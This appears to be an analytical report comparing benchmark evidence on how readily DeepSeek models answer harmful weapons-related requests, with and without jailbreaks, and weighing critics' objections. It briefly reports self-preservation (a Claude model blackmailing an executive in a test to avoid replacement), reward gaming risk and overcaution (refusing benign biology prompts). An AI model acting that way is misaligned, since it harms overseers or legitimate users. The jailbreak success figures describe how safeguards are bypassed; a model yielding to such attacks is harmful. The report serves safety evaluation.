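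The team then added jailbreaks to the requests, and R1's disadvantage disappeared. R1 gave harmful replies to 72.5 per cent of them, V3 to 66 per cent, Gemma to 73 per cent and Llama to 76 per cent. Gemma's harmful replies rose from one to 146. The team didn't break these results down by category, so it is unclear whether the models were equally vulnerable to requests about weapons.

*SoSBench* (2025) used harder material: hazardous requests that take specialist knowledge to answer, in six scientific fields including biology, chemistry and pharmacology. R1 broke the benchmark's safety policy in 84.9 per cent of cases overall and in more than 80 per cent in each field. A distilled version of R1 with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse, at 87.8 per cent.

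OpenAI's GPT-4.1 broke the policy in 50.3 per cent of cases, although it could score as low as zero on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. A model can evidently learn to refuse blunt requests and still answer technical ones. This may partly explain why R1 did so much worse on *SoSBench* than on HarmBench's chemical and biological requests, though the two tests also used different standards for judging replies.

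### DeepSeek's own safety evaluation

DeepSeek published its first safety figures with the peer-reviewed edition of its R1 paper, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. That edition gives results for six public benchmarks and a set of DeepSeek's own questions. It includes scores for R1 and V3 with and without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its service.

For its own test set, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects and translated them into English, making 1,120 across both languages. It used GPT-4o to judge the replies and found that, in a sample, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones more than 95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, which for HarmBench is 100 minus DeepSeek's safety score.

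| Model | HarmBench | DeepSeek's questions | DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 65.0% | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 10.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 33.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17.0% | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.7% | 10.7% | 26.2% |
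| o1 | 16.0% | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 without the filter has a "moderate" level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for DeepSeek's own questions without jailbreaks, where the two models are about three percentage points apart. With jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe replies nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributes this to the lack of a filter when people run open models on their own machines. But V3 without a filter gave unsafe replies to only 36.4 per cent of the jailbroken questions, so the missing filter can't account for most of R1's 85.9 per cent.

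These figures support Cisco's finding that the original R1 was very easy to jailbreak, and they come from the company with the least reason to exaggerate the problem. They also suggest that R1 was unusual among open models, since Qwen2.5 did about as well as GPT-4o. Cisco's results for Llama and the jailbreak results in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* suggest that it was not. How R1 compares with other open models seems to depend heavily on which jailbreaks testers use.

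None of this is specific to chemical or biological weapons. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no separate score for them and doesn't list them among the subjects of its own questions. The closest subjects it lists are terrorism and drug manufacturing, in a group called "Illegal and Criminal Behavior". DeepSeek wrote that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on this group. R1's unsafe rate there was 6.6 per cent with the filter. Without the filter, it was 28.9 per cent, the highest of the six models.

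DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench score to copyright requests, because R1 would write out song lyrics when asked. Those requests can explain only part of the score. If DeepSeek used HarmBench's 400 written requests, 100 of which concern copyrighted text, R1's unsafe rate of 65 per cent means 260 unsafe replies. Even if R1 failed on every copyright request, it must have failed on at least 160 of the other 300, or 53 per cent.

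When DeepSeek judged only R1's final answers and not its visible reasoning, the model's unsafe rate on HarmBench fell from 65 to 42 per cent. By the same calculation, R1 then failed on at least 68 of the 300 requests that don't concern copyright, or 23 per cent. So in many cases R1 wrote something unsafe in its reasoning before giving an acceptable answer. Because users can read that reasoning, the rate that includes it is more relevant for weapons.

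In DeepSeek's test, the filter cut R1's rate of unsafe replies to jailbroken questions from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent, mainly by rejecting 87.3 per cent of those questions. DeepSeek recommends that other companies hosting R1 build a similar filter. The figures without the filter apply to downloaded weights.

DeepSeek also publicly acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous content "such as explosive manufacturing plans", and that the model's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. The company gave no measurements of this.

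### Whether reasoning training changed R1's refusals

In both of these evaluations, the original R1 was less safe than V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained the two models separately from the same underlying model, V3-Base, although *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes V3 as R1's "base counterpart". R1 was trained on some of V3's training examples but never went through V3's full training. Its lower safety therefore does not show that learning to reason weakened V3's refusals, because R1 never had the complete set.

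DeepSeek's account of the training suggests a simpler reason, which is that R1 may have had too little practice at refusing. The company labelled replies to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and used them to train the model that scored R1's harmlessness. But it used rewards of this general kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could teach the model to game the scoring. This explanation is still a guess, because DeepSeek didn't test it by training a second R1 with more safety work.

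Later versions reversed the pattern. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, tested R1-0528 and V3-0324, the March 2025 update of V3, on two sets of harmful chemistry requests:

| Model | Refused, first set | Refused, second set |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 18.5% | 61.0% |
| V3-0324 | 3.3% | 47.6% |

R1-0528 refused more often than V3-0324 on both sets. Its refusal rate of 18.5 per cent on one set is close to the 17 per cent that Anthropic reported for biology questions, but its 61 per cent on the other shows that the rate depends heavily on which requests are used. The laboratory accessed DeepSeek's models through an outside company's API, so a filter could have caused some of the refusals.

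*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also found no disadvantage for the updated R1. Its testers wrote 120 new requests modelled on HarmBench, 20 in each of six categories, including chemical and biological weapons and drugs. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks:

| Model | Harmful replies, plain requests | Harmful replies, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 30.8% | 66.7% |
| R1-0528 | 30.0% | 39.6% |
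| V3.1 without reasoning | 28.3% | 34.4% |
| V3.1 with reasoning | 26.7% | 25.0% |

R1-0528 and V3-0324 differed by at most one reply in 20 in every category on plain requests, but R1-0528 was clearly safer when the requests used jailbreaks.

V3.1, a later DeepSeek model, allows a cleaner test of reasoning's effect because users can switch reasoning on or off. It gave slightly fewer harmful replies with reasoning on, and the difference was larger with jailbreaks. Reasoning evidently doesn't always make a model more compliant, and the original R1's weakness looks more like a result of how DeepSeek trained that version. Part of the reversal could also come from V3 rather than R1, if the March update made V3 more likely to give harmful replies than the December original.

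### The US government's evaluation

Clark had urged the government to run its own tests. On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks covering both performance and security.

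According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of "overtly malicious requests" when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

NIST didn't mention biological or chemical weapons in its announcement, or specify the subjects of the malicious requests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* names phishing and malware as examples. The 94 per cent figure is therefore not official confirmation of the claims about weapons.

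TechRepublic adds that CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines instead of using the developers' interfaces. This can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of the other three. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek's models, run without added filters, with some products that may have had them.

CAISI's comparison is more useful because it includes gpt-oss, an American model with open weights. TechRepublic reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 per cent of the harmful requests, which suggests that gpt-oss resisted CAISI's jailbreak well. Yet NBC News's jailbreak, reported less than two weeks later, worked on the gpt-oss models almost every time. OpenAI may have trained them to resist the common jailbreak that CAISI used but not the one that NBC found. CAISI's result is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek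 had neglected a well-known attack, but weaker evidence that a determined person would find gpt-oss much harder to misuse than DeepSeek's models.

The government also presented the evaluation as a contest. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it showed that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models. CAISI's announcement gives one combined jailbreak figure for the American models, but separate figures would have been more useful for judging whether R1-0528's weakness came from DeepSeek's training or from the lack of a filter.

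### Biology tests from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 deal only with biology, and DeepSeek's models refused very little in either. *RefusalBench* (2026) used 36 biological research prompts and put each to the models five times:

| Model | Refusals in the basic version |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% |

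In *RefusalBench*, R1 refused none of 180 attempts, the closest result in any later test to Amodei's "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". *RefusalBench* gives a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 2.1 per cent for R1's refusal rate, but that treats the five replies to each prompt as independent. If each of the 36 prompts is counted only once, the rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

R1 was not the only model that rarely refused. Models from the French company Mistral and the American company Amazon each refused only one attempt in 180. A third of the prompts were benign, and a helpful model should answer those. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of them, which would frustrate a biologist. *RefusalBench* makes the point in its full title that ranking models by refusal rate can be misleading.

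When the testers framed the prompts in four other ways, R1 refused between 4.4 and 31.1 per cent of attempts. So it could refuse biological questions, but the basic wording didn't trigger refusals. If Anthropic's questions in early 2025 had resembled the basic version, its testers might well have seen no refusals.

*BioTIER* (2026) is a better test of safeguards because its refusal score covers only high-risk biological prompts. It scored 52 models on how often they correctly refused. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 5.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 96.4 per cent. The lowest-scoring model was not the original R1, but the result suggests that DeepSeek had added few safeguards specific to biology by the time it released V3.1.

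*BioTIER* also shows that a comparison with "Claude" depends heavily on the version. Claude Opus 4 scored just above 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.1 per cent. *BioTIER* attributes the high scores of Anthropic's most capable models to their ASL-3 protections. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude was therefore smaller for the less protected Sonnet 4 than for Opus 4. In Anthropic's own 24-question test, however, the two Claude 4 models had refused almost equally often.

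### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek's models had become much better at refusing plain requests by spring 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official API for FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for weaknesses in AI models. The model blocked every plain request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism.

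Jailbreaks undid nearly all of this. The three that the team used had overall success rates of 100, 99.6 and 99.6 per cent, and no subject had a rate below 98 per cent. The jailbreak that always worked was already public, and its creator had designed it for an earlier DeepSeek model. The team estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it.

Struppek and colleagues also checked whether a jailbreak made the model less capable, and found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. Most of the earlier tests measured only whether a model would comply. The result doesn't establish that the answers about weapons were correct, however. The team mentions no comparison with another company's model and doesn't give the number of requests.

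DeepSeek's filter had stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own evaluation of R1, but FAR.AI's attacks through the official interface succeeded almost every time. Either DeepSeek doesn't apply the filter to that interface, or the filter didn't recognise these attacks.

CAISI also evaluated V4-Pro, in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capabilities and cost. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best American models overall, though the gap was smaller in science. V4-Pro scored 90 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 91 for Claude Opus 4.6 and the 71.5 that DeepSeek had reported for the original R1. These questions aren't about weapons, but a jailbroken V4-Pro can still provide much more scientific knowledge than a jailbroken R1 could.

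There is little newer evidence on weapons. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found in October 2026 that V4.1 Flash had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but its tests concerned how the model behaves as an agent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It rates Beam's biological weapons risk as "Limited" because Beam adds almost nothing to what those models already offer, reasoning by which each capable open model makes the next one easier to release.

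### The results side by side

The table gives the main figures from each test. "Harmful" means the tester's judge marked the reply as harmful, unsafe or a breach of policy.

| Test | DeepSeek model | Subjects | Plain requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | R1 | Chemical and biological, including drugs | 46.4% harmful | No separate figure |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | R1 | All categories | 30.0% harmful | 72.5% harmful |
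| *SoSBench* | R1 | Six sciences | 84.9% harmful | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 without filter | Mixed | 25.2% harmful | 85.9% harmful |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | R1 with filter | Mixed | 8.5% harmful | 4.3% harmful |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | R1-0528 | Chemistry | 18.5% and 61.0% refused | – |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | R1-0528 | Mixed | 30.0% harmful | 39.6% harmful |
| NIST | R1-0528 | Not stated | – | 94% answered |
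| *RefusalBench* | R1 | Biology, partly benign | 0.0% refused | – |
| *BioTIER* | V3.1 | High-risk biology | 5.6% refused | – |
| Struppek and colleagues | V4-Pro | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism | 100% refused | 98–100% answered |

Nearly all of these tests measured willingness, and their results agree most closely on jailbreaks. Cisco's test, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* and DeepSeek's own evaluation all found that jailbreaks usually got harmful replies from the original R1 when no filter was in place. Only FAR.AI reported a jailbreak result specifically for weapons requests, and it tested a model released more than a year after R1. The rates for R1-0528, 39.6 and 94 per cent, differ so much that the choice of jailbreak must matter a great deal.

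When given plain requests, R1 turned down a good share of the blunt ones in HarmBench but far fewer of the technical ones in *SoSBench* and *RefusalBench*. This difference is consistent with most of the plain-request results, and it would explain why Anthropic's expert questions were not blocked while the Wall Street Journal's reporters ran into refusals.

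## How critics answered, and the replies

The Chinese commentators who answered Amodei and the readers who complained under Cisco's post objected that a rival was making the accusation, that American models had the same fault, or that it makes little sense to demand refusals from a model anyone can download and alter. They made little effort to show that R1 refused dangerous requests.

### Amodei's business interest

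Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and in early 2025 he wanted the US government to tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's releases made those limits "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Willison (2025) linked to the essay in a weblog post of the same name on 29 January, a week before ChinaTalk published the interview.

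The essay argues that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it will take millions of chips, which American companies will have. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000. A company can collect that many through smuggling and gaps in the rules, but a million would be much harder to hide. The essay concludes that well-enforced controls will determine whether China gets such AI at the same time as the United States. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* critically described this position as a wish to live under all-powerful AI owned by Americans rather than by the Chinese.

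Amodei also praised his own product in the essay, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained well ahead of DeepSeek's model in many tests and that on coding and conversation there was "just no comparison". A week later he told Schneider that DeepSeek had done worst on bioweapons, so people's suspicion was understandable.

Anthropic later linked the threat from R1 to chip controls. When Representative Stevens asked how urgent the threat from models like R1 was and what Congress should do, Clark first recommended keeping DeepSeek from the infrastructure it needs "to surpass U.S. AI developers". R1's weights were already on thousands of computers, so chip controls could only slow down its successors, which would also help Anthropic's business.

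ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected reactions to the interview from Chinese social media, where several accounts had posted full translations. The WeChat account AI趋势全天候 ("AI Trends Around the Clock") agreed that AI safety is important but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another, 子川投资笔记 ("Zichuan's Investment Notes"), objected to Amodei's reasoning about the race between the US and China, arguing that he considered containing China more critical than AI safety itself and was quietly shifting responsibility for the risks onto China.

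The second criticism is more probing because Amodei does connect safety with an American lead. He told Schneider that if the United States were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would have no time to spare. People who accept this argument will see chip controls as a safety measure, while those who don't will see a trade policy that uses safety as an excuse. Testing R1 can't settle their disagreement, which is about how governments and companies would use a lead.

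Some of Amodei's statements count against the charge that safety was only a pretext. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said he would be "happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods", meaning Anthropic's techniques for making models more reliable. A company that valued safety only as a selling point would want to keep such methods to itself. In the essay, he wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek as an adversary. He also argued for chip controls there without mentioning bioweapons, so he evidently didn't think he needed the bioweapons claim to make his case.

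In the best-known short reply, Adler wrote that Anthropic "obviously has some incentive to say this", then asked readers to consider what would follow if the company was right. Adler had worked for OpenAI, another of DeepSeek's competitors, but he also criticized Anthropic in the same article. He accused it of weakening its security commitments just in time to comply with them, and doubted whether it had tested its own models to their limits.

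His argument also depends very little on trusting Anthropic. He accepted that R1 was "not yet highly capable" in biology. He worried about how quickly other companies catch up, since DeepSeek had roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI previewed it. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help ordinary people make bioweapons. If DeepSeek matched that model as quickly and released it the same way, the missing safeguards would matter a great deal, whatever Anthropic's motives had been in February.

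Adler also reached the opposite policy conclusion to Amodei. He called "winning the AI race" the wrong strategy and wanted agreements between the major powers, with the chemical weapons bans as a precedent. A reader can therefore accept everything Anthropic reported about R1 and still oppose chip controls.

Another reply is that Amodei and Clark both said R1 wasn't yet a serious danger, which a company that only wanted to frighten people would have left out. But these statements also partly served Anthropic's interests, because they suggested that a competitor was behind. Clark also said that R1 had beaten the latest Claude models on the hardest questions from one weapons test. This admission was more awkward for Anthropic because it gave the company no commercial advantage.

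OpenAI had the same commercial reason as Anthropic to criticize DeepSeek, but it concentrated on politics and economics. In its own submission to the White House, it called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", according to The Decoder. Commercial rivalry can explain why both companies complained about DeepSeek, but not why Anthropic raised biological risks. Anthropic's long-standing interest in those risks is a likelier reason.

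Anthropic's motive matters more for some claims than for others. Outsiders have since confirmed that the original R1 was easy to jailbreak, and DeepSeek's own figures support this, so readers don't have to rely on a competitor for that claim. But no one outside Anthropic has reported checking its 24 questions or its biology scores, so readers have good reason to keep the conflict of interest in mind when judging those.

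### Whether American models got easier treatment

One reader wrote under Cisco's post, "None of the issues mentioned was new to any LLM," and thought the model's nationality was the only difference. Another told the company to stop making premature statements that sounded like "pandering to big players and undermining a disruptor".

The critics had a point about the headlines. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, but few articles warned about Llama. OpenAI's open models later did badly in NBC News's test too. These results give little support to the claim that American models in general resist jailbreaks and Chinese ones don't.

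The objection is weaker for plain requests about chemistry and biology. There, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found many more harmful replies from R1 than from a small Llama model or DeepSeek's V3. This suggests that R1 had a weakness that not all other models of the time shared. It is not evidence against Chinese models as a group, since V3 is also Chinese. Claude and o1-preview also resisted Cisco's jailbreaks far better than R1 did.

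Clark came closer to a real double standard when he turned from misuse to accidents. In his June statement, he described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, working as an assistant at a fictional company, learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some scenarios, Claude tried to blackmail him. He added that models from every major AI laboratory behave similarly, but concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". He offered no evidence for the claim about China. If models from both countries show the same fault, the claim that only one country can manage it depends on a view of their governments.

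Amodei had given a better reason in the ChinaTalk interview. He said that one law could cover all American companies, so each could know the others were following the same safety rules, but that no such law could bind companies in both the United States and China. This is true, but at the time such a law was only a possibility. Adler pointed out in May 2025 that no federal or state law required American developers to test their models for such dangers, and that some had broken voluntary promises to do so.

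In China, the WeChat account 风投十年 ("Ten Years of Venture Capital") made another version of the charge, calling Amodei's "level of double standards" astonishing. It said he had called DeepSeek's model unsafe and told talented Chinese researchers they had no future at the cutting edge, then invited them to America. Amodei did say he hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, for Anthropic or another company, and second that they would take the risks seriously where they were. The invitation may have been tactless or self-serving, but it doesn't bear on whether R1 refused anything.

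### Refusing too much

Other critics questioned whether refusals are good. According to ChinaTalk, the Weibo user 宝玉xp wrote that many people were already annoyed with Claude for "constantly blocking content and limiting functionality". One reader of Cisco's post said the company had run "a self-censorship benchmark" and was boasting about it, and another thought that not blocking prompts "seems like a feature".

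Anthropic accepts that refusals have drawbacks. Clark told Congress that the versions of Claude made for American intelligence agencies refuse less often when handling classified material, which he listed as an improvement. A later version of Claude refused nearly all the benign prompts in *RefusalBench*.

A simple calculation shows when a refusal is worth its cost. Let *p* be the share of people asking a particular question who mean harm, *H* the extra harm that an answer would let one of them do, and *B* the benefit to an honest person. Refusing does more good than answering if

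*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one asker in 10,000 is malicious, a refusal makes sense only if the harm from answering that person is at least 9,999 times the benefit to each of the others. Most questions about crime, drugs or insults won't meet that threshold, which supports the critics, but a real step towards a weapon that could kill thousands of people could easily meet it.

The calculation also shows why Anthropic stressed that R1 answered even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. Such wording pushes *p* towards 1, and then almost any extra harm justifies a refusal. People who complained that Claude refuses too much presumably did not mean requests like these. So the over-refusal objection is strong against a general score such as Cisco's, which mixed weapons with subjects like misinformation, but does little to weaken Anthropic's narrower claim.

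*H*, however, is the *extra* harm. If R1's answers were wrong, or no more useful than a library book, *H* would be close to zero and refusing would prevent very little harm. The disagreement about refusals therefore depends on uplift, which nobody has measured for R1.

### A model with no jail to break

An unnamed reader defended open models in a comment under Cisco's post, saying that DeepSeek, like Llama, was open and so had "no jail to break". In this view, the weights are a component, like an engine, and whoever builds a product with them should add the safety features. Another reader described guardrails as a simple and reliable way to add them. A third noted that Nvidia and Amazon were already offering R1 to business customers and assumed that the companies were satisfied about the risks, perhaps because they had added their own protections.

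This is sensible for businesses. A bank that uses R1 on its customer-service page can filter the questions and answers, as DeepSeek does on its own service. A low refusal rate in the bare weights doesn't mean every product built on them will be dangerous.

The same reader wrote that a model's guardrails belong in its terms of service. R1's MIT licence doesn't restrict how people use the model, and even a stricter licence would do little to deter someone planning a biological attack.

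That is also the main reply to the component argument. A person who wants help with a weapon will download the weights and add no filter. The strength of the safeguards DeepSeek trained into the model matters because no others will be in place.

But users can remove those safeguards as well, as Adler pointed out. ChinaTalk noted that within weeks of R1's release, programmers had posted modified versions of DeepSeek's models on Hugging Face that they claimed were "uncensored". Once one skilled person has done this work, everyone else can download the result.

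If so, training R1 to refuse more would have made some difference, but less than Anthropic's criticism implies. Many people use R1 through a website or an app, where they can't change the weights and where the host may not have added a filter. Someone acting on impulse might give up after a refusal instead of looking for an altered copy. Trained refusals in an open model probably help deter casual users but won't stop determined ones.

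Amodei and Adler agreed that R1 lacked safeguards but disagreed about how much its open weights mattered. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his essay would have been almost the same if DeepSeek had offered the model only as a hosted service, and that in the market the availability of weights was mostly "a red herring". He thought a model's power mattered more than its openness for security, too. Adler gave three reasons to worry about DeepSeek, the first being that its models were free to download. The other two were that no one could enforce safeguards on them and that DeepSeek was outside American jurisdiction.

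Adler's argument is stronger on weapons, because DeepSeek can't add a filter to copies it has already released or suspend the people who use them. Amodei's view makes sense only while models are too weak to help much, as he believed R1 was.

Neither of them concluded that governments should forbid open models. In a written question in September 2025, Stevens asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licences for open models that raise national security risks. Clark recommended that the government be able to test any leading model, "foreign or domestic, open or proprietary", but didn't take up the suggestion of licences.

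### What a textbook already contains

An answer that repeats a textbook gives a would-be attacker very little. This is a strong objection to Enkrypt AI's example about mustard gas and DNA. It may also apply to some of the replies that other testers counted as harmful, since most of those testers judged whether the model would answer, not whether the information was hard to find.

Amodei anticipated the objection by saying that Anthropic asks models for hard-to-find information. If that is right, an accurate answer would give a person something an ordinary search doesn't. This is the most important difference between his claim and the security companies' results.

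But Amodei was describing the questions, not R1's replies, many of which were probably poor, given its low scores on Anthropic's pandemic-pathogen tests. He also used two phrases that differ in meaning. "Can't be found on Google" suggests information that is close to secret, while "can't be easily found in textbooks" could include anything in a specialist journal that a determined graduate student could find in an afternoon. His description could be true even if most of the questions were of the second kind.

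Even public information can help when someone selects and explains it. Adler wrote about testing whether a model could serve as an expert in a user's pocket, and Anthropic's tests of R1 included troubleshooting biological protocols. A capable model might use only published knowledge to identify which of a beginner's steps went wrong, which a textbook doesn't do. The objection that the information is already public is therefore weakest for models that can hold a long technical conversation, and strongest for a single reply that states a fact.

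Anthropic could let outsiders check how obscure its questions are without publishing them. It could give the list in confidence to a few biologists, allow each a fixed time with a search engine and a university library, and report the share of answers they found. The objection that the information is already public would be largely right if they found 20 out of 24 answers, and largely wrong if they found two. Anthropic hasn't reported such a check for the questions it put to R1.

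The company has indirectly conceded much of the point for R1. Clark told Congress that the model posed no materially new risk, which he could hardly have said if its answers had given people important weapons information that they couldn't get elsewhere.

### What DeepSeek had promised

In June 2025 Clark told the committee that DeepSeek, unlike every leading American laboratory, had not published a policy requiring it to test its models for dangerous capabilities and add suitable guardrails. In a written answer in September, he said DeepSeek "has not publicly committed to the basics of responsible model development and deployment".

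That is hard to reconcile with the safety pledge the Wall Street Journal mentioned in February. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reported that DeepSeek signed it in December 2024, the month before R1's release. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort. An English copy, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists "Beijing DeepQuest AI" as a signatory, apparently a literal translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name.

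The signatories promised, among other things, to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, to protect their data and to test their models. Three of the promises bear directly on R1:

| Promise of December 2024 | What DeepSeek published about R1 |
|---|---|
| Have experts red-team models before each release or update | No safety tests in the January 2025 paper; an evaluation in *Nature* in September |
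| Tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and potential risks | Abilities and some limits in January; a discussion of misuse in September |
| Take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects | Advice in September that hosts should add a filter |

The September version of Clark's claim was wrong as he worded it, unless by "the basics" he meant something more demanding than these promises. DeepSeek had publicly committed to red-teaming, which most people would call basic. His June version is much easier to defend, because a joint pledge isn't a company policy, and this one has no rules for what a signatory must do if a test goes badly.

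It doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons either, and gives priority to testing how large models perform in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. Singer compared it with the commitments that mostly Western companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both sets include promises of red-teaming and openness about risks, sometimes in identical words. The Seoul commitments focus on setting limits for severe risks and deciding in advance what to do when a model reaches them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

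Signing the Seoul commitments didn't guarantee much. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates at least five of the eight companies it compares as having signed and published a safety framework, but it couldn't establish how far two of the five had put theirs into practice. Clark was right that the American companies had published more, but it's less certain that they had all done more.

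Clark also wrote in September that DeepSeek hadn't disclosed what testing, if any, it does before releasing a model. The safety evaluation published in *Nature* that month disclosed some testing, but it compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after R1. DeepSeek must therefore have done at least some of the work after R1 was public, and the evaluation doesn't show that the company kept its promise to red-team the model before release.

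Accounts differ on what DeepSeek did next. In July 2025, the alliance's backers presented updated commitments at a conference in Shanghai, with a stronger promise to assess how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commented on the article that the second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first round.

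*Special Edition* (2025), a report on the conference by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, fits the reader's version somewhat better. It says five new companies joined the original 17 and mentions no departures. But it calls the disclosures on the commitments' website "relatively generic" and says they give no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. So even if DeepSeek did contribute, outsiders would have learned little about how it tests for weapons risks.

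Chinese officials and their advisers have since voiced the same general worry as Amodei. At the Shanghai conference, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the state-affiliated research academy that promotes the commitments, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By September 2026, China's AI regulator had flagged risks from combining AI with biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Neither warning was about R1 or endorsed Anthropic's tests, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as an American excuse for holding China back.
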